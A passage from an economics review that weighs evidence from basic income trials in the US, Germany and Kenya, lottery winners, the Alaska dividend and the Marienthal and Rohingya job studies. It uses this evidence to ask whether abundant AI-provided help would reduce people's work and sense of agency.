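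Such before-and-after figures can mislead, as the OpenResearch trial shows. By the survey measure, about 58 percent of people who received $1,000 a month had a job at the start, and about 72 percent did during the program. Among people who received only $50 a month, the share rose from 59 to 74 percent. Without that comparison group, the larger payments would have appeared to raise employment by 14 points. The economy was recovering from the pandemic, and people who join a program at a bad moment in their lives often find work again without help.

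Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The Economic Security Project cites a 10-point rise in full-time work among participants in Ithaca, New York, while Corinth and Mayhew list the same pilot as having no effect on employment. Both can be right, because moving from a part-time to a full-time job doesn't change whether a person is employed. The 10-point rise is also a change over time, whereas the finding of no effect comes from comparing recipients with people who weren't paid.

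The two sides also describe the OpenResearch trial differently. The Economic Security Project writes that people who cut their hours often gave up a second or third job to be with their children, and that single parents in the trial were 18 percent less likely to work two jobs. That may well be true of single parents, but Vivalt and colleagues found that, across all recipients, work fell mostly because people left their main job.

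The favorable reading has some firmer support in Arlington, Virginia, where participants' median monthly income from work rose by 36 percent, against 9 percent in the comparison group. Corinth and Mayhew also list a 12-point gain in employment there. With 200 recipients and 100 people in the comparison group, these results could be partly luck. Cash may help some people into work by paying for a car repair or a training course, while letting others stop working. Taken together, the better pilots suggest a modest fall in paid work.

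### Agency and dependency

These trials measured hours worked, earnings and mood best. A modest fall in hours gives some support to the claim that help lowers effort, at least at paid work. The argument for withholding help also requires that people lose agency, and there is much less evidence on whether they do.

OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024) on agency defines agency as the ability and resources to think about, plan and pursue goals that fit one's values. Interviewees in the trial said the money let them consider more possibilities. But if the definition includes resources, giving people money raises their agency automatically. Someone who worries about unlimited AI help is instead asking whether people who have the resources will still form aims and act on them.

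The German researchers asked participants how autonomous they felt, and recipients scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the comparison group. This is encouraging, but it is one question about a feeling, and people with an extra 1,200 euros a month have good reason to feel freer whether or not they do anything new.

The results on how people used their freedom were mixed. The American recipients had more ideas for businesses but mostly didn't start them, and spent more time on leisure but no more on improving themselves. The Germans saw more of their friends and were more generous. In a New York program for artists, recipients spent nearly four hours a week more on their art than non-participants, according to the Economic Security Project, though the recipients may have been more committed artists to begin with. Time diaries don't show whether people chose their extra leisure or drifted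 into it.

The best test of dependency is what happens when the help stops. In the American trial, the gaps in employment and earnings shrank after the payments ended and were no longer statistically significant. In Germany, the gains in mood continued after the payments ended. These results are not what we'd expect if three years of cash had left people unable to cope without it.

American recipients became 4.2 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to report a health problem that limited their work; 28 percent of the comparison group reported one. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that recipients may have seen doctors more often and received more diagnoses, or that people without jobs may have come to think of themselves as disabled because this carries less stigma. The difference was no longer significant by the end. Still, families in the Seattle and Denver experiment applied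 for disability benefits more often in the decades after their payments stopped, and a similar pattern could take just as long to appear among these recipients. Participants gave researchers permission to follow their official records for 30 years.

Even a clear result on dependency would come from people who had good reasons to stay employable. The German payments were closer to abundance than those in a typical pilot, since they doubled some recipients' incomes, while the American ones added about 40 percent. Neither was enough to live on comfortably without a wage. Both lasted longer than most pilots, but everyone knew when the money would end.

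The two trials provide almost no evidence on the other three differences. Recipients could still earn money by working. The help came as money, so Kenzie had to take the class and the licensing exam herself. And the 107 recipients in Germany were too few, in a country of more than 80 million, to change what employers offered or what neighbors thought of a healthy adult who stayed home on a weekday.

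## Twelve years of basic income in Kenyan villages

In 2018, the charity GiveDirectly began paying villagers in Siaya and Bomet, two poor rural counties of Kenya. Some will receive money every month until about 2030. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) describes the study's design and reports what had changed after nearly two years. Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.

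Before the payments began, 85 percent of households had gone hungry at some point in the previous year. Most farmed, and about one in five ran some other kind of business. The researchers randomly divided 295 villages, with about 250 people in each, into four groups:

- In 44 villages, every adult receives about $22.50 a month for twelve years.
- In 80 villages, every adult received the same monthly sum for two years.
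- In 71 villages, every adult received about $500 at the start, in two installments.
- In 100 villages, nobody received anything.

The monthly payment covers basic food and perhaps a little health care and schooling. Each adult receives it on their own phone, so a woman who leaves her partner keeps her payments.

This design narrows two of the gaps between cash trials and abundance, the first of which is duration. By the earlier calculation, for a household that plans forty years ahead, a two-year promise is worth 8 percent of a lifelong payment and a twelve-year promise is worth 43 percent. Banerjee and his colleagues hoped that "at least in the first years 12 years feel like forever".

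The second gap is the number of people paid. Paying everyone in a community, which economists call saturation, lets effects on local wages and customs appear. But saturation in Kenya was only local. Villagers still bought goods from outside and hired workers from places that received no money.

### What the longer promise changed

When the researchers returned in late 2019, households promised twelve years of payments and those promised two years had received the same amount to within $3 on average. *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income in Kenya*, a page by Innovations for Poverty Action, which collected the data, explains that the two groups differed only in what they expected to receive later. Any gap between them at that point must therefore come from expectations, including what people expected their neighbors to spend.

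The table compares each group with the villages that received nothing. An asterisk marks a difference that isn't statistically significant. Dollar amounts are adjusted for Kenya's lower prices.

| | No payments | Twelve years | Two years | Lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses per village, including farms | 73 | +10 | +3* | +15 |
| Monthly business income after costs, per village | $54,500 | +52% | +27% | +65% |
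| Yearly payments into savings groups, per household | $274 | +$192 | +$22* | +$44 |
| People with signs of depression | 47% | −8 points | −7 points | −4 points |
| Yearly hours worked, per household | 2,752 | +62* | +110* | +79* |

Villages with the twelve-year promise gained about three times as many businesses as those with the two-year promise. If the length of the promise made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 12 percent of the time. The trial had too few villages for precise comparisons between payment plans, and Banerjee and colleagues call these comparisons suggestive.

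The difference in saving is much clearer. Households with the twelve-year promise put far more than the others into rotating savings groups, which many Kenyans use. Members pay in regularly and take turns collecting the whole pot. If ten people each pay in $5 a month, one of them collects $50 each month and can buy something they couldn't buy with $5.

But the savings figures come from a phone survey in autumn 2022, which asked about the previous three years. The two-year payments had ended by mid-2020, so for most of that time only the twelve-year group was receiving money. Some of the gap probably reflects that extra cash rather than the promise of future payments.

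The longer promise made little difference to well-being. Depression fell by similar amounts in both monthly groups, and significantly less among people who had received the lump sum. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that lump-sum recipients had already put their money at risk and had no further payments to fall back on. All three groups rated their lives about 0.2 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. People with the two-year promise bought more household goods, as one would expect when their payments were about to stop.

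### Work, wages and prices

Households promised twelve years of basic income did not work less overall. Their total hours rose by 62 a year, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 3 percent. They shifted from wage work to working for themselves. They spent about 100 fewer hours a year working for wages, a drop of 10 percent that came entirely from farm jobs, and 96 more hours on their own businesses outside farming. They also spent 66 more hours on their own farms, although that increase could be due to chance.

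The switch seems to have raised these households' incomes. They earned $276 a year less in wages but $693 more from their nonfarm businesses. Their total income, excluding the transfers, was 20 percent higher than in the comparison villages, though this estimate narrowly misses statistical significance.

Under Metcalf's model of duration bias, people with the longer promise should have worked less than people with the shorter one, because they were much richer over their lifetimes. Households with the longer promise worked 48 fewer hours a year, or about 2 percent less, but the margin of error is roughly 170 hours either way. The true figure could be anywhere from a drop of 8 percent to a small increase. The trial can't show how much a longer promise reduces work, but it makes a very large reduction in the first two years unlikely.

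Saturation also made effects on local wages visible. Based on elders' reports, pay for hired farm workers was 19 percent higher in the twelve-year villages than in the comparison villages. Pay for construction workers was about 40 percent higher, but that estimate is rough, and the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 77 percent. About 40 percent of villages hired too seldom to have a usual wage.

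Wages could have risen because recipients had become reluctant to work for others, or because villagers with money wanted to hire more people. To find out which, the researchers asked people the lowest pay they would accept for a public works job. Recipients wanted only about 3 percent more than people in the comparison villages, so most of the rise in wages seems to have come from more hiring. Total paid work in the villages didn't fall, which suggests that workers from elsewhere took the jobs that recipients left. If every village in Kenya had received payments, there would have been fewer such workers, and wages might have risen further.

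Banerjee and colleagues found no clear change in shop prices, but their data were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful rise. Better evidence comes from Egger, Haushofer and colleagues' *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), which studied a separate trial of lump sums in Siaya. According to GiveDirectly's summary, that program delivered cash worth more than 15 percent of the local economy, and prices rose by only 0.1 percent on average. Each $1,000 transfer led to about $2,500 of economic activity, because recipients' spending became other people's income.

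Land was different, because nobody can produce more of it. Households in the twelve-year villages valued their farmland 22 percent higher than households in the comparison villages valued theirs. The values are owners' guesses, since hardly anyone in the area sells land.

There is little sign after two years that paying everyone weakened the expectation that adults should work. Drinking, a common worry about giving people money, doesn't appear to have increased either. In the 2022 survey, people in the twelve-year villages thought that about seven of their neighbors drank every day, compared with nine in the comparison villages, and they reported no change in their own drinking.

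### Why people kept working

Banerjee and colleagues explain the pattern of new businesses with a simple model. Some households could run a profitable business if they first paid a large setup cost. They can't borrow, and their savings lose value over time. In one simulation, a household has $1,432 in savings and earns $210 a month. Monthly payments add another $131, and the business costs $2,900 to start.

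A household that receives the lump sum opens the business at once. One with the twelve-year promise saves until it can afford to open the business. One with the two-year promise never opens it, because the payments would end soon after the household had saved enough, leaving little to invest in the business. If the business costs half as much, or the payments are twice as large, all three households open one. In this model, the length of the promise matters only because money to invest is scarce.

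The lump-sum villages support this account. Residents there had no promise of future money, yet their businesses grew at least as much as those in the twelve-year villages. All three payment plans helped people buy stock and tools, which made an hour of their own work more productive. Money can also free up time. GiveDirectly's *Sending monthly payments to people living in extreme poverty in Africa* quotes Syprosa, a Kenyan recipient who used to walk a long way to a dam for water. She paid a $20 deposit for a tap at home and now pays $5 a month to keep it.

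New businesses also need customers. Most of the growth was in shops, which rose from about 11 to 15 per village in the twelve-year group and mainly sold goods made elsewhere. Villagers had wanted more of these goods than they could afford, and the payments let them buy more. Existing businesses also had room to grow. Walker, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Slack and Economic Development*, find that poor economies have a lot of idle capacity. A mill that stands still for half the day, for example, can serve more customers without raising its prices. The researchers expect cash to produce meaningfully smaller gains in places with less idle capacity, such as cities.

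Abundance would remove both of these conditions. If AI could deliver soap and maize flour to every home for almost nothing, a village shop would have no customers, and nobody would need to save up for its stock. The Kenyan payments clearly raised the reward for effort rather than replacing the effort, and that difference matters throughout the comparison with AI.

The steady hours in Kenya may therefore reflect two opposing effects. Being richer gives people a reason to take more time off, while having stock and customers gives them a reason to work more. If the two roughly canceled out, abundance would leave people with only the reason to work less. Recipients asked for only slightly higher pay, which suggests that the first effect was weak in Kenya. But they often went hungry, and even with an extra $22.50 a month, they still wanted to earn money for many things.

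### Initiative and the sense of control

The trial is still evidence against the simplest form of the withholding argument, that a guaranteed income makes people passive. Many recipients left jobs on other people's farms to work for themselves, which took planning and involved risk. The guarantee may have made that risk easier to accept, because a family whose shop failed would still have money for food.

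One result fits the withholding argument better. When asked how far they felt in control of their own lives, people with the twelve-year promise scored 0.2 points lower than people in the comparison villages, whose average was 16.75. The other two groups scored about 0.1 points lower, which could easily be chance. Banerjee and colleagues find the twelve-year group's result puzzling, and write that the long-term payments seem to "disempower the households even as it makes them happier".

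The effect is small and only marginally significant, and among so many measures a few such results will appear by chance. The recipients may also have been describing their situation correctly, since a foreign charity now provided a good part of their income. Even so, the result is a warning that people can show more initiative while feeling less in control. Data on aspirations would tell us more directly about agency. Innovations for Poverty Action lists aspirations among the outcomes the researchers planned to measure, but the 2023 paper doesn't report them.

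### After the first two years

The twelve-year payments have been running for more than eight years, but no full set of results has appeared for the period after the first two. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (June 2026) reports nothing newer from this trial. It announces a ten-year follow-up in Kenya, but that study covers a separate program of one-time payments.

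Besides the 2022 phone survey, the only later evidence comes from a survey in May and June 2020, during Kenya's first pandemic lockdown and the hungry season before harvest. *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) found that most of the new businesses were still open, but recipients no longer earned more from business than the comparison group did. In the comparison villages, earnings from nonfarm businesses had fallen by 71 percent since the previous autumn.

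In the comparison villages, 68 percent of people had gone hungry in the past month. The figure was still 5 to 11 percentage points lower in the villages that had received money, and it was lowest in the twelve-year group, whose payments were continuing. Hunger was also less common in the two-year group, although its payments had largely ended. This is some evidence against dependency, but only for the first few months without the money.

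The early business gains may not last even in normal times. In a Ugandan program described in GiveDirectly's review, young people who received a one-time grant earned more than others for up to four years, but by the ninth year the others had largely caught up. Continuing monthly payments might work differently, and the Kenyan trial could show whether they do. How people cope when a twelve-year income stops will remain unknown until after 2030.

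## Income for life: lottery winners and the Alaska dividend

The Kenyan villagers know that their payments will stop, but a lottery winner can save a large prize and draw on it for life. Among people with the same number of tickets, chance alone decides who wins. Alaskans have received a yearly payment since 1982, with no end date. Lottery prizes can be very large but go to scattered individuals, while Alaska pays a small sum to almost everyone.

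### Lottery winners in Sweden and the United States

*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) followed about 200,000 Swedish lottery players of working age through government income records. Some held savings accounts that awarded prizes instead of interest, as half of all Swedes did in the late 1980s. Others subscribed to a monthly lottery that raises money for the Social Democratic Party, or had won a place on a morning TV show, where they drew the scratch card that set their prize. The researchers compared only people who had the same chance of winning a given sum. Most prizes were tiny, but almost 1,500 were worth at least $140,000 after tax.

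Lottery winners cut back on work immediately, and they were still earning less ten years later. For every $100 they won, they earned about $1.10 less each year. A $140,000 prize therefore lowered yearly earnings by roughly $1,500, or 5.5 percent of the average. It shortened the work week by 1.3 hours and at first lowered the share of people working by 2 percentage points. Spouses also cut back, but by much less, which fits the German researchers' view that it matters who controls the money.

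Some of the TV show's winners received between $1,400 and $7,000 a month for 10 to 50 years, effectively a basic income. Cesarini and colleagues found that winners' behavior fit the standard model of lifetime planning fairly well, whether the money came monthly or all at once.

Swedish lottery winners did not become entrepreneurs. A $140,000 prize lowered self-employment income by 7.7 percent, and winners were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation. In the Kenyan villages, people with a twelve-year income started businesses. This difference supports the explanation that the Kenyans had lacked starting capital, which is easier to get in Sweden.

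Americans responded roughly twice as strongly. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used tax records on 90,731 people who won at least $30,000 in a state lottery, comparing them with people who won in later years. The median prize was $68,000 before tax. After tax and spread over a lifetime, the average prize was worth about $8,000 a year, within the range of many basic income proposals. Winners' wages fell by about $3,800 a year, or 11 percent.

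For every dollar of extra yearly income, American households earned about 50 cents less and paid 10 cents less in tax on their earnings, so they could spend an extra 60 cents. Golosov and colleagues found smaller responses in the European studies even when they measured everything the same way, and they warn against applying one country's figure to another. If Sweden and the United States differ this much, we can't safely use either figure to predict how people would respond in an economy where work no longer pays.

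The American lottery figure provides a check on duration bias. OpenResearch's three-year payments lowered households' other income by 28 cents per dollar received. Under Metcalf's model, a patient household should respond about eight times as strongly to the same payment for life, and so would give up more than $2 of earnings for every dollar received. The American lottery figure is less than twice OpenResearch's.

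The comparison is loose, because OpenResearch recruited people with low incomes and lottery winners come from all income groups. But winners in the bottom quarter of incomes cut their yearly earnings by only $1.30 per $100 won, compared with $3.10 in the top quarter. The difference between the effects of three-year and lifelong money is therefore probably even smaller for people like OpenResearch's recipients.

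Most of these prizes were far too small to live on. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, covers several studies that include much larger prizes. Between 85 and 89 percent of the winners in those studies kept working. The average prize ranged from just under $400,000 in a Swedish study to $7.2 million in an American one. Even the American winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. At 2.5 percent interest, a 44-year-old with that much could spend about $210,000 a year before tax until age 80.

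People seem to respond less to each additional dollar once a prize is very large. If every $140,000 lowered the share of people in work by 2 percentage points, as in Sweden, a prize of $7.2 million would lead most winners to stop working, but few winners quit. Winners may still have cut their hours a lot, because someone who goes down to three days a week still counts as working. A few enormous jackpots also raise the average prize, so the typical winner probably received much less.

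Many Swedish winners used the money to take unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time or to shorten their hours. Their effort fell if it is measured in hours worked, but someone who takes three weeks off to build a boat and then goes back to work has set an aim and acted on it. This behavior therefore gives little support to the claim that generous help destroys agency.

Winners were more likely to keep working if their job was rewarding and central to their identity, and older winners were more likely to retire. Chan and colleagues infer from the high share who stayed that work provides more than pay. If they are right, the finding is only partly reassuring about unlimited AI help, because these winners still wanted to work after receiving the money, but AI could eliminate the jobs they chose to keep.

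### Why a winner is a poor stand-in for a citizen under abundance

A lottery prize makes a person richer without changing the wage they can earn, so economists value lotteries as a way to measure the income effect by itself. A bookkeeper who wins and keeps working still earns a bookkeeper's wage, and still has colleagues and clients who need the accounts done. With unlimited AI help, those clients would use AI instead.

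Most people around a lottery winner still work. Winners who quit will find their friends busy on weekdays, and may have to explain how they spend their time. Both are reasons to keep a job, and both would weaken if nobody needed a wage. On the other hand, if everyone had free time, society might offer better company and more to do.

People who play lotteries also differ somewhat from the rest of the population. The Swedish players were 48.6 years old on average, about seven years above the population average, and those outside the savings lottery had less education than other Swedes of the same age and sex. Among the American winners, 39 percent were women and 45 percent were married, compared with 51 and 58 percent of all tax filers of working age. But their wages and employment rates were close to average, so these differences are a smaller problem than the fact that jobs stay open to winners.

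A bigger concern is that work has already shaped the winners. By their forties, most people have trained for a job and built routines and friendships around it. Someone born under abundance would have no such habits. In Sweden, younger and older winners cut their yearly earnings by similar amounts, which is mildly reassuring, but even the youngest had grown up expecting to need a job.

### A dividend for every Alaskan

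Alaska has paid its residents for long enough that some grew up with the money. After state legislators quickly spent an oil windfall of nearly $900 million in the 1970s, voters set up the Alaska Permanent Fund to invest part of the state's oil royalties. Since 1982 the fund has paid a yearly dividend to nearly everyone who has lived in the state for at least 12 months, including children.

Because everyone in Alaska receives the dividend, researchers have nobody in the state to compare recipients with. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) therefore compares Alaska with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states. The weights were chosen so that the average resembled Alaska in employment, age, sex, education and industry during the five years before the dividend. For employment, the best match combined Utah, Wyoming,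 Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. In both the real and the synthetic Alaska, 63.9 percent of people aged 16 or over had a job before the dividend began. If the two rates differed afterward, the dividend could be the reason.

Employment hardly differed between Alaska and its synthetic twin. Between 1982 and 2014, the share of people with a job was 0.1 percentage points higher in Alaska. To see how large a gap chance could produce, Jones and Marinescu repeated the comparison 1,836 times for other states and starting years. About 94 percent of these comparisons produced a larger gap than Alaska's.

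The share of Alaskans working part-time was 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent, higher than in the synthetic state, and married women accounted for much of the increase. Some people had probably moved from full-time to part-time jobs, though others may have entered the workforce part-time.

The employment result is imprecise, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. Using the Swedish lottery results, Jones and Marinescu calculate that the dividend would have lowered employment by about 1.7 points if its only effect had been that Alaskans worked less because they were richer, and the data can't rule out a drop of that size.

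Jones and Marinescu think the dividend also created jobs. Alaskans spend some of the money in local shops and restaurants, which then hire more people. Based on earlier research, they estimate that this spending would raise employment by 1.0 point, offsetting more than half of the 1.7-point drop.

Their evidence for this is indirect. The dividend seems to have reduced work in industries that sell mainly to customers elsewhere, and so gain little from local spending, but its effect was close to zero in industries that serve local customers. An earlier study by Feinberg and Kuehn is consistent with this. It compared Alaskans who received different amounts, depending on the year and their family size, and found that people worked less when they received more. That method misses the benefit of busier shops, because that benefit reaches the whole state.

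The explanation depends on local businesses hiring people when customers spend more. If abundance meant that machines stocked the shelves and cooked the meals, extra spending would create few jobs to offset the income effect.

The dividend is also very small compared with what abundance would provide. It was $331 per person in 1984, has generally exceeded $1,000 since 1996, and reached $2,072 in 2015, or about a dollar an hour over a full-time working year of 2,000 hours. In a 2017 survey, 55 percent of Alaskans said the dividend had no effect on work, 21 percent said the effect was positive, and 16 percent said it was negative. Almost nobody could live on the dividend, so it doesn't show whether Alaskans would keep working if they didn't need to.

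### Taxes, wages and the next generation

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, pays its members a larger dividend than Alaska's, about $4,000 a year per person, from casino profits. *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee and colleagues, 2010) found no effect of these payments on how much people worked, according to Jones and Marinescu. Tribal members are a small part of the surrounding economy, so their spending is less likely than the Alaskans' to have hidden a drop in work. But the casino needed staff, and those jobs may have offset part of any drop.

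Neither the tribe nor Alaska taxes its people's wages to fund the payments. A country without oil or a casino would probably have to, and over decades the tax could change how much people save and what parents do for their children. No trial can measure this. *Universal Basic Income: A Dynamic Assessment* (Daruich and Fernández, 2024) uses a simulated economy instead.

The simulated people become adults at 16, with skills and savings that depend on what their parents invested in them. They decide whether to go to college, then work, save, raise a child and retire. Daruich and Fernández set the model's numbers to match American households around 2000 and checked the model against real evidence. Simulated lottery winners earned about $2 less per year for every $100 they won, which is between the Swedish and American results.

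Another check compares the model with data on children. Dahl and Lochner found that an extra $1,000 a year from a tax credit for low-paid workers raised children's math and reading scores by about 4 percent of a standard deviation. In the model, the same sum raised the skills of children in poor families by 1 to 3 percent of a standard deviation, which is at the low end of the range that Dahl and Lochner's data allow. As long as their parents don't have to pay for it, more money helps these children a little in both the data and the model.

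In the 2022 revision of the paper, every adult receives the equivalent of $1,000 a month in 2020 prices. The table compares three versions of the policy with an economy that has no basic income. Welfare is the percentage change in lifetime spending that people would consider as good or bad as the policy. When only one generation receives the money, the welfare column covers that generation's children. The figures for the permanent policy describe the economy after it has fully adjusted. The first people born under that policy lose less, 12.8 percent.

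| Who receives the money and who pays | Hours worked | Parents' investment in children's skills | Welfare of people born later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generation receives it and nobody pays | −9.6% | +6.7% | +8.4% |
| One generation receives it and pays for it through a wage tax | −17.1% | −3.2% | −5.7% |
| Everyone receives it permanently, funded by a wage tax (long run) | −21.3% | −11.5% | −22.3% |

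Cash trials resemble the first row, because a charity or government program supplies the money and recipients' taxes don't change. In that case, parents share the gain with their children, but once the public has to fund the payments, parents invest less than they would have without a basic income.

The reason is that funding the permanent version requires raising the average tax on an extra dollar of earnings by almost 35 percentage points. Skills then bring in less after tax, so parents invest less in them and fewer young people go to college. People also save less, so the economy eventually has 27 percent less capital. Wages fall by about 4 percent and output by 20 percent. Since there is less income to tax, the rate has to rise further. After-tax incomes become much more equal, but in the model that doesn't make up for the losses.

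Daruich and Fernández discuss two models by other economists in which a basic income of similar size raises welfare in the long run. Both models use consumption taxes to fund it and omit parents' investment in children. When Daruich and Fernández switch to a consumption tax in their own model, every generation gains on average, though they attribute this to the change of tax rather than to the basic income. If they hold the amount of capital fixed, today's adults gain and the loss to later generations shrinks to about 4 percent. Whether a basic income raises or lowers welfare, and by how much, therefore depends on how the government funds it.

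Daruich and Fernández also model automation as a higher chance that a worker will spend a long period without a job. A basic income still lowers welfare for every generation, but it does less harm to people who are already adults, because they chose their education and savings before the risk rose and can't choose again. People born later can prepare for the risk, and they lose even more from the basic income than they would in a safer economy.

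In an earlier 2021 version of the paper, Daruich and Fernández modeled automation in more detail, with higher productivity and more demand for college graduates. They concluded that a basic income might be useful during the transition, for people whose skills go out of date, but would still do harm in the long run.

Even with more frequent job loss, most people in this model have jobs, and the tax on their wages pays for the basic income. Under abundance there would be hardly any wages to tax, so the money would have to come from the owners of the machines, and the wage tax that does so much damage in the simulation would no longer matter. But parents in the model invest in their children's skills largely to raise their future earnings. Without wages, they would have little reason to teach their children anything. Real parents also teach their children to swim and play the piano without thinking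 of future pay, so the model would probably exaggerate the loss, but it provides no way to estimate by how much.

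## Work compared with cash where there are no jobs: a refugee camp and Marienthal

Lottery winners and Alaskans who wanted a job had some hope of finding one, but most people in Marienthal, a factory village near Vienna, did not. The textile mill that dominated the local economy closed around 1930, during the Great Depression. Unemployment soon affected about three-quarters of the families, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*.

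### Marienthal after the factory closed

Paul Lazarsfeld, Marie Jahoda, Hans Zeisel and other researchers from Vienna studied the village of Marienthal between November 1931 and May 1932. The material they collected included the histories of 62 men and women, time sheets for 80 people and meal records for 40 families, according to the history blog Migrant Knowledge (2020).

The villagers had far more free time than before and did less with it. *Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933) reports that loans from the workers' library fell by about half, although borrowing had become free. Men walked slowly down the main street and kept stopping, while women, who still had households to run, walked faster. The psychologist Oeser (1939) adds that political and debating clubs disappeared, that people came late even to meals, and that 88 of 100 men carried no watch. Many children worded their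 Christmas wishes as "If I could wish, I would like".

These families lived on a very small dole, and some children ate large meals on payday and went hungry later. Their decline resembles the one that the withholding argument predicts, but nobody had given them too much. The decline in Marienthal is evidence against the idea that hardship builds agency.

The original Marienthal study can't establish what harmed the villagers, because they lost their work and most of their income at the same time. It also had no comparison group, as Kasy and Lehner (2025) note in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, their evaluation of a job program in the same place ninety years later.

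### Jahoda and Fryer on what a job provides

One woman in Marienthal said that the day she went back to the factory would be the happiest of her life, and "not only for the money". Jahoda later built a theory around this idea. Besides pay, which is its manifest benefit, a job has latent benefits that people receive without looking for them: a daily structure, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, a recognized place in society, and regular activity. Even a dull job provides some of these. Jahoda thought most people would find them hard to replace alone, so someone who lost a job but kept the full salary would still be worse off.

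The psychologist David Fryer offered a rival explanation in the 1980s. He thought Jahoda portrayed people as too dependent on institutions to organize their lives. He argued that people have aims of their own and plan ahead, and that unemployment harms them mainly because poverty and insecurity stop them from acting on their plans. A man who can't afford the train fare and doesn't know what he will live on in March has little reason to plan ahead. On this account, a secure income would have restored much of what the people of Marienthal lost.

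Some of the Marienthal evidence fits Fryer's account. Jahoda and colleagues sorted families into four types: unbroken, resigned, desperate and apathetic. The unbroken families had the most money per person and the apathetic ones had the least. Other evidence fits Jahoda's account better. Chan and colleagues review studies of layoffs and plant closures, which find that losing a job harms mental health and life satisfaction more than the lost income can explain. But adjusting for current income doesn't remove the effect of worrying about future income, which Fryer also blamed for the harm.

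If Fryer was right, a secure supply of everything people need would remove most of the harm of joblessness, whereas Jahoda's view implies that people would still lack something even if they were well fed. One way to find out who was right is to give some people without work money and others a job that pays the same.

### The experiment in the Rohingya camps

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) compared work with cash in three refugee camps in Bangladesh. The refugees were Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people who fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar in 2017. Bangladesh bars them from formal employment, and military checkpoints make it risky to look for informal work outside the camps. Only 11 percent of the sample had worked in the previous month. Refugees often asked the researchers for something to keep their hands occupied.

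The experiment lasted eight weeks and included 745 adults aged 18 to 45, about 30 percent of them women. The researchers randomly assigned whole blocks of the camps to one of three groups:

- About 415 people received a job that paid 150 taka ($1.77) a day, for an average of three days a week.
- About 165 people received the same weekly total, 450 taka, for answering a five-minute survey.
- About 165 people received 50 taka a week for the survey.

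The job was to walk around the block four times a day and mark on picture sheets what fifteen neighbors were doing, such as napping or sitting at a tea stall. This took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told workers that aid organizations would use the counts to improve services. The pay was high by camp standards, enough to at least double what a person could consume in a week.

Hussam and colleagues combined seven measures, including depression, stress, self-worth and sense of control, into one index of psychological well-being. Compared with the group that received almost nothing, the job raised the index by 0.21 units. Cash raised it by 0.06, which could be chance. The difference between the two effects is very unlikely to be chance. Workers' depression scores improved by 0.24 standard deviations, more than the 0.15 that another study found for a year of weekly counseling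 among Rohingya mothers. Workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which they couldn't have done just by telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

At the end, the researchers offered the workers one more week and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. About 70 percent were willing to work for nothing. Most of them, or 55 percent of all the workers, also turned down 200 taka for a short survey so that they could do the unpaid work instead. The average participant had about 200 taka in savings. The abstract of the published article by Hussam and colleagues gives a figure somewhat higher than 55 percent, with 66 percent willing to give up cash payments and work for free.

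These results favor Jahoda, but they don't match her list very well. Some workers received a calendar of their workdays, to test whether structure helped, and they did no better than the others. The job led to few extra conversations, and people who had been more idle beforehand did not benefit more. The clearest gain was in how valuable workers felt to their families. Men felt more valuable when they had the job and less valuable when they received only the cash, although the job and the cash brought in the same amount of money. Women felt more valuable in both cases.

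That pattern is a problem for anyone who hopes to recreate the benefits of work under abundance. A refugee who earned 450 taka provided something the family needed. If AI supplied every family with whatever it needed, hobbies and clubs could still structure the day, but people would find it harder to feel needed as providers.

The experiment is also a weak test of Fryer's theory. Eight weeks of cash did not make the refugees' future more secure, and people who can't legally take a job or move freely have few plans to spend money on. Cash improved well-being more in the Kenyan and German trials, where recipients had more ways to use it. A job may have the largest advantage over cash where people can buy the fewest ways to fill their days.

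Eight weeks is also too short to show whether people would still enjoy counting their neighbors after five years. The refugees lived in a conservative community that expected men to earn, which probably made unearned cash less welcome.

### The job guarantee in Marienthal

In October 2020, the public employment service of Lower Austria began guaranteeing a job to everyone in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, who had been unemployed for at least nine months. The program ran until March 2024. After about eight weeks of training, participants took a subsidized job with an ordinary employer or joined a new social enterprise. They earned at least the minimum wage for their occupation, around 1,500 euros a month. They could turn the job down without losing their benefits, but nobody did. Lukas Lehner explains in UKRI's *Helping long-term unemployed people back into work*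 that the organizers asked participants what problems their communities faced instead of imposing tasks.

Some of these jobs would never have existed in the market. Werner V., 60, had sent out more than 600 job applications in three years before the program employed him to document Marienthal's history with the local museum. Other participants planted a garden where anyone could pick vegetables for free. Employers had put almost no value on the labor of people like Werner, and in this respect the program resembles abundance more closely than any of the cash trials do.

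Kasy and Lehner helped design the program so that they could measure its effects. They matched the first 62 participants in pairs by age, sex, education, health and similar characteristics. One person in each pair, chosen at random, started four months before the other. In February 2021 the early group had begun work and the late group was still waiting.

Income averaged 1,280 euros a month in the early group and 888 euros in the late group. On a scale from 0 to 1, well-being was 0.73 in the early group and 0.58 in the late group. An index of the manifest and latent benefits of work was 0.68 in the early group and 0.57 in the late group. Social inclusion was also higher in the early group, at 0.76 compared with 0.52, but only 43 people answered these questions, and a gain that large would appear by chance about 8 percent of the time. Depression and anxiety hardly differed between the groups,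 whereas depression did differ in the camps.

The index needs careful interpretation because it averages five latent benefits with financial strain. Financial strain improved the most and accounts for almost a third of the total gain. Of the latent benefits, only social recognition improved by more than chance would easily explain, though activity came close. The gains in time structure, social contact and shared purpose were smaller and could all be due to chance.

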